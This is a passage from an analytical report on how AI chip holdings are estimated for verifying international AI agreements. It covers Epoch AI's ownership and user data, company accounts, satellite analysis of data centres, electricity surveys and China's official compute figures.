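For the last step, let *h* be the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* their discount. A dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by this factor:

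(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50 per cent and *d* between 5 and 10 per cent, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

Epoch AI had no recent analyst estimates of the companies' shares for 2025, so it adjusted the older ones using their capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Keeping Meta's share at 11 per cent would have meant that the fraction of Meta's capex going to Nvidia fell in 2025, during a rapid AI expansion. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

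That judgement seems sensible, but small judgements can shift estimates by large numbers of chips. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so one percentage point of its sales is about 130,000 H100e. That is many times the size of the smallest projects that Baker and colleagues want inspectors to detect.

### The 4.5 million without a named company

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, cites Epoch AI's data on the ownership of 20.2 million "chips". The data assign 15.7 million to named companies, 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

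Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. It puts China's share of the world's computing power at just over 5 per cent, which is consistent with 1.12 million out of 20.2 million H100e (5.5 per cent).

Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, held about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, with the combined computing power of 852,000 Nvidia H100s (852,000 H100e). An inspector who mistook the H100e figure for a number of chips would think about 332,000 were missing.

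Seven companies account for practically all of the 15.7 million. Epoch AI puts the five hyperscalers at 71 per cent of the total in the last quarter of 2025, and CoreWeave and the AI developer xAI make up the rest:

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 million | 71 per cent |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4 per cent |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3 per cent |
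| Chinese companies | 1.12 million | 6 per cent |
| Other | 3.36 million | 17 per cent |

Most of "Other" probably belongs to ordinary businesses whose holdings nobody has added up. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI (known as neoclouds), firms that buy chips for their own use, and research laboratories. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though neoclouds own many of these projects. In Epoch AI's charts, "Other" also includes some known holdings, such as the 120,000 H100e that Tesla told investors it had in September 2025.

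Most smuggled chips must also be in "Other", because the 1.12 million for China covers only chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. That would be 9 to 48 per cent of "Other".

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for, and they treat that million as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The ceiling depends on the accuracy of the 15.7 million figure. About half of that figure is the hyperscalers' Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI allocated by estimated shares of revenue, putting the hyperscalers' holdings at about 60 per cent of all Nvidia compute. If the true share were 55 per cent, another 650,000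 H100e would have no named owner. The calculation also assumes that the seven named companies have no hidden clusters of their own.

Epoch AI uses "ownership" loosely. It assigns all of Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis, to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. This makes sense for a study of who controls AI compute, but a treaty would need a rule on which co-owner must declare the chips.

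### Ownership and use

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them, mostly from hyperscalers. Google and Meta, by contrast, own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, because they also need chips for advertising, search and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

Epoch AI therefore keeps a separate set of estimates, *AI Chip Users* (2026), for five American developers. A chip counts as used if it is working and available to the developer, even if it is sometimes idle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

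| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own statement of electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's electrical capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
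| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements and data-centre estimates |

Among the developers that rent their chips, OpenAI has the best-supported chip count. The company disclosed using 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures to chip counts by assuming that OpenAI's mix of Nvidia models matches what Nvidia was selling at the time. An installed H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, and a GB200, a common version of Blackwell, needs about 2,090.

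OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives a second estimate. At $2 an hour, one H100e costs $17,520 a year, so the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent in 2025 would have paid for an average of 930,000. Its capacity roughly tripled during the year, so the number in December must have been well above the average. Epoch AI's fuller version of this calculation gives 1.64 million, 6 per cent below the estimate from power. The two estimates differ much more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

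Anthropic has published no comparable figure. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from 1.4 GW, a number in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and could have reasons to understate its rival's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending suggests an even lower figure. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, 42 per cent of what OpenAI spent, while 1.4 GW is 74 per cent of OpenAI's power. The gap may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less by using Google's and Amazon's chips, but Epoch AI can't tell which.

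For Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the calculation is:

4.98 million H100e owned × 69 per cent operating × 46 per cent used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The 46 per cent figure is partly guesswork. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but did not make clear whether she meant chips, power or money. Epoch AI then had to estimate DeepMind's part of each half. It thinks DeepMind's overall share could be from 32 to 67 per cent.

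### Counting the same chips twice

Adding owned chips to used chips gives too large a total because the two datasets overlap. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis data centres, from SpaceX, which had bought xAI. The site holds about 280,000 H100e. If Anthropic's use had otherwise stayed at its December level of 1.19 million H100e, the deal would have raised it to 1.47 million. SpaceX owned about 1.4 million in mid-2026, so the sum would be 2.87 million. That sum counts Colossus 1 twice, and counting it once gives 2.59 million.

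Resale can worsen double counting. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, so the neocloud, Microsoft and the customer can each truthfully include the same chip in their capacity. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by counting each cluster once, under its operator.

Cloud companies also complicate attribution by running developers' models for their own customers. The chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft customers might equal 25 per cent of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI neither paid for them nor controlled them. It includes the equivalent chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic does pay for them. A treaty that required developers to report their compute would have to specify in advance whether to count such chips.

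### From announcement to operation

Chips can take weeks or months to start running after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating if the average delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. Evidence on the delay is limited. In early 2025 CoreWeave reported a delay of about three months, and by the end of the year it reported that chips were running "within weeks".

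Companies announce chips long before that. Three public claims show how far the stages can be apart:

| Claim | Announced or ordered | Delivered | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's GPUs | January 2024: plan to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year and finish it with the equivalent of 600,000 | Epoch AI estimates 829,000 H100e by December 2024, including AMD chips | About 562,000 H100e in December 2024 |
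| Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas | 2025: 400,000 GB200s for a reported $40 billion | No public figure | About 100,000 chips in September 2025 and 200,000 in March 2026 |
| Anthropic's own TPUs | Late 2025 to early 2026: $21 billion of orders, with a target of 1 GW (about 600,000 chips) in 2026 | Probably none in 2025, perhaps some in January 2026 | No public figure |

Meta never confirmed whether it met its target. Epoch AI's estimate of its Nvidia chips alone, about 603,000 H100e, suggests it did. Omdia's figure for the year's purchases, 224,000, is a third below the planned 340,000, but it may cover only part of the year. The figure for chips in operation ranges from 368,000 to 778,000, so Meta could have bought everything it announced and still had far fewer than 600,000 running.

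The $40 billion figure that the Financial Times reported for Abilene implies a price of $100,000 per chip, but a GB200 typically costs less than $50,000 even with its networking. The figure may therefore include buildings or a later expansion. Oracle can't have spent that much on one site by November 2025, because its entire capex in the four quarters to that month was about $35 billion.

A company's claim can be ambiguous about which sites it covers. Amazon said it would have a million Trainium2 chips online by the end of 2025, and You and colleagues took this to support their forecast for a single campus in Indiana. Epoch AI now estimates that about 700,000 were installed there. Another 300,000 or so were probably at a site in Mississippi, so Amazon's number looks right for the two campuses combined but much too high for Indiana alone.

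The size of SpaceX's fleet on a particular day is uncertain, even though the fleet is unusually well documented. The company reported 1.0 GW of capacity on 31 March 2026 but gave no figure for 31 December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 and 2 were operating the equivalent of 554,000 to 714,000 H100s at year-end, depending on whether a second group of 110,000 Blackwell chips had started to come online. If a treaty had frozen stocks of operating chips on that date, SpaceX's limit could have varied by the equivalent of 160,000 H100s.

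### What company accounts can show

Accounts are better evidence than announcements, but accountants record money, and getting from money to chips takes assumptions.

In 2025 Microsoft's capex was about $110 billion, Google's $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion, but none of them discloses how much went on AI chips. Amazon spent more than any of them, but part of that paid for warehouses. Because Oracle leases its data centres, the "vast majority" of its capex goes on computing equipment, and each dollar probably buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's. Epoch AI estimated directly from capex that Microsoft accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and Meta for 11 per cent, but the shares it adopted were 21 and 13 per cent. For Microsoft, the difference is worth about $6 billion a year.

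Companies also report future commitments, such as the $40 billion of cloud contracts that Meta disclosed it had signed in October 2025, but a signed contract may not supply any chips for months. CoreWeave's accounts help to show how slowly one of Meta's deals started. Meta had agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave reported revenue of about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with 45 and 20 per cent coming from two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. No other customer accounted for more than 10 per cent, so Meta paid at most about $200 million that quarter. That is an annual rate of $800 million, about a third of the contract's average.

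Depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out, roughly indicates how much hardware a company has in service. SpaceX disclosed that its charge for GPUs rose by $1.67 billion in 2025. That corresponds to about $10 billion of additional GPUs in service for the whole year if SpaceX spreads the cost of a GPU evenly over six years, or $6.7 billion if it uses four years. Chips installed in December would barely affect either figure. SpaceX also combines its cloud rentals with other infrastructure costs, so a reader can't tell how much capacity it rents from others.

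CoreWeave once disclosed much more. Its 2025 share prospectus gave 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts (MW) at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. The increase works out at:

290 MW ÷ 197,000 GPUs ≈ 1,472 watts per GPU

This is close to what an installed H100 or H200 needs, so Epoch AI could identify the generation of chip without CoreWeave naming it. For 2025 the company published only its power capacity, which reached 850 MW. Epoch AI estimates from this that CoreWeave had 497,000 GPUs running, plus some awaiting installation. The documentation puts the uninstalled stock at 79,000 but the combined total at 520,000, which is only about 23,000 more than the number running. One of those numbers must be wrong, and CoreWeave's published accounts don't show which.

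Customers are often anonymous too. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that generated a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from its customers. This is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but Nvidia doesn't name the company or state the amount. The chips' locations are even harder to determine. The hyperscalers build data centres in many countries but report their capex as a company-wide total, and Epoch AI doesn't try to assign the chips in its ownership data to countries.

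## Checking chip counts against data centres and electricity use

Company accounts rarely show where chips are, but large AI data centres are easy to spot because their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations are mostly outdoors. Epoch AI looks for this equipment in satellite images and combines what it finds with permits and company statements to estimate how many chips each site has. It publishes the results in a collection formerly called Frontier Data Centers.

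### From an image to an estimate

Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements and its own earlier research. If it knows only the county, it searches free, low-resolution images for freshly cleared land and then buys sharper ones. It draws on four main kinds of evidence:

- **Satellite images** show when builders cleared the land, finished the roof and installed the cooling. At 30 centimetres per pixel or better, an analyst can count the fans on each cooling unit.
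- **Permits** often list the backup generators, because diesel engines pollute the air. Generators may cover a site's whole peak load, but at the largest AI sites they increasingly cover much less.
- **Grid connections** limit what a site can draw from outside, though gas turbines on the site can add to it.
- **Company documents** sometimes give the power capacity or the number of chips directly.

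Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the building can use. Epoch AI predicts the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, size and fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to servers and networking. The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling must also remove.

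One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry's standard conversion (3 gallons per minute per cooling ton, and 4,396 watts per ton), that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, less than 1 per cent above the model's estimate.

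Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has unusually good evidence. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and its account of methods allow a reader to follow the estimate:

1. Satellite images date the land clearing for the first two of eight buildings to about the end of May 2024.
2. By June 2025, Building 1 had its cooling in place. Sharp images of the campus show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI recognised as air-cooled chillers.
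3. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total power per building, some from cooling or chips and others from direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.
4. It assigns 103 MW of this to IT equipment, a figure that the site's developer, Crusoe, had reported.
5. Crusoe also disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. That makes about 127,000 H100e per building and 1.02 million for all eight.

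In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with a total of 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW each. The match is reassuring, but Oracle and Crusoe are partners in the same project, so it doesn't establish what the images alone would have shown.

Epoch AI's stated error is a better guide for sites where companies disclose less. It expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site the size of Abilene, that range is 589 to 1,154 MW, or about 730,000 to 1.43 million H100e if the site used the same chips. The cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of the values Epoch AI had for comparison, but Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those comparisons, so it may do worse on new sites.

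Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external fans.

It is also hard to tell from images whether a finished building is running. Abilene's Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but few cars were parked beside them. A month later Oracle said that 200 MW was operating, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI now estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 started running in late May. Its updated timeline therefore shows 100,000 chips operating in March, rather than the 200,000 in an earlier estimate.

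AI hardware researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal too little about chip numbers, chip types and power use to track computing power well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that satellites cannot see chips indoors, but defends the method for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so this assessment is not independent. Abilene supports both positions, because the images dated construction well but the chip count came from Crusoe.

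### How much of the world the collection covers

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, by mid-2026 the collection covered sites with roughly 3 million H100e, about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million then known. The share was low because Epoch AI concentrated on the largest sites, where public evidence is easiest to find. It also mostly chose sites in the United States and left out most sites that opened before 2024.

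Coverage has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026, and Epoch AI's figure for 3 December is 46 per cent. These are shares of deployed computing capacity, whereas the earlier 15 per cent was a share of chips sold, so not all of the increase comes from finding more sites.

The December figure has a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent, so between 21 and 70 per cent of the world's working AI compute could be at sites that were not counted. Epoch AI thinks many data centres below 100 MW are missing from the count. A site just under that size could hold tens of thousands of H100s.

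The site estimates are also not fully independent of the sales estimates they might be used to check. Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips a building contains, so it infers them from what the owner had bought about a quarter earlier. Conversely, it estimates xAI's holdings from xAI's data centres. Epoch AI avoids circular reasoning, but if it has the wrong mix of chips for an owner, that error will carry over into its estimates for the owner's sites.

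### From power to chips

The basic calculation is:

chips = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ power per installed chip

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power its IT equipment uses. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence. The power figure for each chip must include the chip's share of server and network power, as in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

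For a site that can draw 50 MW in total, with a PUE of 1.4 and GB200s in the Blackwell racks:

| | H100s | Blackwell racks |
|---|---|---|
| Power for IT equipment | 35.7 MW | 35.7 MW |
| Power per installed chip | 1,450 W | 2,090 W |
| Number of chips | 24,600 | 17,100 |
| H100e per chip | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total H100e | 24,600 | 42,700 |

The Blackwell site has 31 per cent fewer chips than the other site but 73 per cent more computing power. With a PUE of 1.2, the totals rise to 49,800 H100e for the Blackwell site and 28,700 H100e for the other. An inspector who knew only that a site could draw 50 MW could therefore misjudge its computing power by a factor of two.

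Huawei's chips widen the range further. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e, or 476 per megawatt. Abilene has 1,237 per megawatt. At Horinger's ratio, the 50 MW site would hold about 17,000 H100e. Empty racks also lower the count. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Horinger to match a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent, and without that adjustment the estimate would have been about 107,000 H100e.

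Newer chips can also raise a site's computing power much faster than its electricity use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that IT power at the site will grow by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, from 237 to 395 MW, while computing power will more than quadruple, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100 equivalents. If a treaty set its threshold in megawatts, each generation of chips would let a site have more computing power without crossing it.

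### Average use and late installation

An electricity meter records a site's consumption, which is lower than its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption at the sites it covers is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site that uses an average of 35 MW could therefore have a capacity of 44 to 58 MW. At a PUE of 1.4, it could hold 21,600 to 28,700 H100e if it used H100s, or 37,400 to 49,800 if it used Blackwell racks.

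Published totals of electricity use often contain an assumption about this percentage. A Harvard-led team estimated that 403 large American data centres used 82 terawatt-hours in a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*, the researchers multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and by an estimate of how hard it ran. The sites averaged 39.9 MW, so at full power they would have used:

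403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 141 terawatt-hours

The central estimate is 58 per cent of that. Converting the 82 terawatt-hours back into chips would reproduce the capacity figures the researchers started with.

Installation delays the rise in electricity use after chips are imported. Epoch AI allowed three months for Horinger's newest building to fill with servers after construction finished, and a similar period for the first building at Abilene. Suppose a company imports the 17,100 Blackwell chips for the 50 MW site in equal monthly batches over a year, and each batch takes three months to install. At the end of the year, about 4,300 chips would not yet be installed, and the rest could draw at most 37.5 MW. If they ran at 60 per cent of that maximum, the meter would show 22.5 MW.

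### Comparing imports with electricity use

These delays and load factors matter for Malaysia's plan to detect smuggling. It would make data centres disclose both the AI chips they import and the power they use, so that officials can look for mismatches. If a company has imported enough chips to use 50 MW and its site uses far less, some of the chips may have gone abroad.

In the example above, the site uses 22.5 MW and every chip is still in the country. The same reading would fit a company that had secretly shipped 44 per cent of its chips abroad, installed the rest at once and ran them at 80 per cent of capacity:

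50 MW × 56.25 per cent of the chips × 80 per cent = 22.5 MW

That is about 7,500 missing chips, or 18,700 H100e, with nothing on the meter to distinguish the smuggler from the slow builder.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* makes several of the same objections. H100s and H200s are rated at 700 watts and B200s at 1,000, but a chip's draw under a real workload can differ. An estimate also needs the server configuration and the site's PUE, and chips may be delivered long before they are used. The article concludes that reliable checks would require physical inventories or some way of tracking individual chips. Using rated power alone, a 50 MW site would appear to hold 71,400 H100s, nearly three times the number it could run.

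Officials could partly address some of these problems by asking for the model and installation date of each batch of chips, using peak demand instead of the yearly average, and metering the IT equipment separately from the cooling. But an operator could still keep electricity use up by running other equipment. Cryptocurrency mining produces the same steady load, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

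Electricity data are more useful for disproving false claims that a site is running a large number of chips. A site with a total supply of 10 MW and a PUE of 1.2 can run only about 4,000 GB200s at full power. If its operator claimed to be running all 17,100, officials would have good reason to visit. The comparison would work best for choosing sites to inspect, especially new ones whose power use stays low long after the chips should have been installed.

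### What official energy surveys collect

Most official electricity statistics can't separate data centres from other customers, let alone AI chips from other servers. US surveys of utilities' sales generally sort customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. In Virginia, the Harvard-led researchers estimated that large data centres accounted for 15.5 per cent of the state's electricity sales. Dominion, the state's largest electricity seller, estimated that data centres bought 28 per cent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold. Both estimates could be right, because they cover different areas and the researchers included only large sites they could verify, but there is no federal count to check them against.

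In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, launched voluntary pilot surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data centre. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) listed the survey topics, which included annual electricity use, on-site generation, floor area, cooling, PUE and "server metrics". Each company would answer only some of the questions, and the results would not count as official statistics.

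On 27 November EIA proposed an annual national survey, Form EIA-872, of every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 responses a year and plans to start in 2027. One megawatt would run about 690 H100s or 480 GB200s, so the survey would cover clusters much smaller than those that most concern treaty researchers.

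An inspector may still learn very little from the form. According to EIA's notice, it will cover energy use and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", but the notice doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies must answer them. In April, the agency said it was planning a mandatory survey. EIA would publish only aggregate results, so export-control officials couldn't use them to check a particular company's imports.

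Other federal data may come from utilities instead of data-centre operators. Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would make EIA add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey of the electricity industry, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The report also describes a federally approved plan for utilities to keep a register of customers that use 50 MW or more. A utility has less reason than a smuggler to misstate a site's electricity use, but it doesn't know which chips the site contains.

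Texas offers the best evidence on whether companies answer such surveys. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reported that fewer than a third responded to an earlier state survey. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, then sent a questionnaire of more than 250 questions to 461 current and proposed projects. The governor had paused grid approvals for large new data centres until the audit was complete, and ERCOT said it would report any project that failed to respond. *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (KEDT, 2026) puts the response rate at 95 per cent.

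By early December, only six projects had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual survey answers. Some developers were apparently worried about revealing exact locations, so ERCOT offered to name only the county. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) lists the survey's main headings, which include power, water, cooling, finance and ownership, but not computing hardware. The ownership answers could help investigators trace who controls a site, if they were allowed to see them.

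The European Union has a broader scheme. A 2024 regulation requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year, including how much electricity the whole site uses and how much its IT equipment uses. The PUE can be calculated from those two figures instead of guessed, but they don't show how much of the electricity goes to AI chips rather than ordinary servers.

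National energy estimates can't provide an independent check on chip counts either. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimate American data-centre electricity use by multiplying shipments of IT equipment by the electricity each device uses. Checking chip sales against their estimate would largely mean checking one set of shipment figures against another.

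## National compute statistics and China's official figures

China's government is unusual in regularly publishing a national total for AI compute, which it calls "intelligent computing" capacity. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) gives the official figure as 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, or about 2.62 million H100e at FP16. A government can order companies to report what they hold, so its total could in principle settle questions that outsiders have to answer with guesses about prices and smuggling. But officials announce this total without a chip count, and they seem to have changed its definition in 2025.

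### Who reports, and what the total includes

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) usually announces the figure once a quarter. The National Data Administration, which promotes a nationwide network of computing centres, publishes matching figures in its own reports. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, provides the fullest account of definitions.

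CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) divides computing power into three kinds. Ordinary servers supply basic computing, GPUs and other accelerators supply intelligent computing, and large scientific machines supply supercomputing. CAICT left out personal computers, phones and small devices at the edge of the network, as well as everything in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. It estimated the world's intelligent computing from shipments:

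intelligent computing = sum over the last six years of (AI chips shipped that year × their average speed)

CAICT's shipment-based total assumes that chips work for six years and that buyers install all of them. CAICT later published a second kind of total, which covers computing infrastructure (data centres and AI computing centres). For 2021, its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) gives 202 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds by shipments and 140 EFLOPS by infrastructure. The shipment-based total is 44 per cent higher.

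The government also collects figures directly from operators. In January 2025 Shanghai passed on an MIIT order requiring every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks to register on a national online platform. The notice (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025) defines a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold was about 250 kilowatts, enough for roughly 170 installed H100s.

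MIIT, the National Data Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, then jointly ordered a broader stocktake. Shanghai's instructions for it, Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), required telecoms operators, cloud companies and owners of computing infrastructure to report their position at midnight on 31 March 2025. This included their computing capacity, the number of chips, the share of those chips made in China and how full their racks were. The survey covered finished sites, sites under construction and planned sites.

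This is close to a treaty declaration. The reporting company is primarily responsible for its figures and normally can't change them after submission, and the city promised to trace errors and hold companies to account. If other regions collected the same answers, the central government has much of the information that ChinaTalk had to estimate. MIIT's public announcements omit the chip count and the domestic share.

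Operators have reasons both to overstate and to understate their compute. A local government that paid for a computing centre wants it to look large. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* relays Chinese media reports of "fake" and "pseudo" clusters of 10,000 GPUs. A company with smuggled chips may prefer to leave them off an official form, especially one that requires a count of foreign chips.

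China's national monitoring platform covers only part of the intelligent computing capacity the country reports. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), China reported 1.88 million PFLOPS (1,880 EFLOPS) at the end of March 2026, of which 1.37 million PFLOPS were connected to the platform. The unconnected 510,000 PFLOPS, 27 per cent of the total, equal about 516,000 H100e.

A platform also can't necessarily control the facilities connected to it. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that a national platform, possibly the same one, monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule work on only 110,000 PFLOPS, or 7 per cent of capacity at the end of 2025. Live monitoring would still be better evidence than a form, since an operator would have to fake a continuous stream of data instead of one number, but for now only Chinese officials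 can see that data.

### The official series

The current series for China's intelligent computing capacity starts at 748 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025 (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development*, 2025). The reported figure was 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 (People's Daily, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*) and 1,590 EFLOPS for the whole of 2025 (Xinhua, *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025*, 2026). In 2026, it was 1,882 EFLOPS for March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026) and 2,185 EFLOPS for June (Lin and Zhang, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026).

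| End of | EFLOPS | H100e at FP16 | Average added per month since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | 0.76 million | |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million | 13 EFLOPS |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 134 EFLOPS |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 97 EFLOPS |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 101 EFLOPS |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million | 136 EFLOPS |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 9.91 million | 141 EFLOPS |

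CGTN labels the March 2026 total as FP16. Most of the other announcements don't state the numerical precision, but MIIT's growth rates compare their totals directly. For example, the 177 per cent rise it reported for June 2026 is the increase from 788 to 2,185.

MIIT's new five-year plan sets the 2030 target, which Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) describes as a quadrupling. If the deadline is the end of 2030, China would only have to keep adding capacity at about the rate it reported for the summer of 2026.

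Some figures in the series are hard to reconcile. Growth was almost flat in the second quarter of 2025, and then the total doubled in six months. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports that the NDRC put capacity above 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July 2026. Combined with MIIT's figures, this would mean China added at least 265 EFLOPS in July and at most 142 in August and September together. More likely, the two agencies count slightly differently.

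The official count of large sites is also puzzling. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026) relayed MIIT's July 2026 count of 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each. Xinhua's report on the end of September also gives 52, although national capacity had risen by the equivalent of 412,000 H100s in between. Either all the new capacity went into existing large sites and smaller sites, or officials updated the capacity figure but not the site count.

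### The jump from 90 to 748

China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) gives MIIT's total for the end of 2024 as 280 EFLOPS, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. Three months later, the figure for intelligent computing alone was 748 EFLOPS, more than eight times the earlier figure.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's (MIIT) figure for China's intelligent computing capacity rose roughly eightfold in a quarter, probably because the ministry changed how it counted. China can't have installed that many chips so quickly. The market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had also already estimated the country's 2024 capacity at 725 EFLOPS, as the reporter 谷 wrote in February 2025. Their estimate is close to MIIT's later figure and eight times its earlier one.

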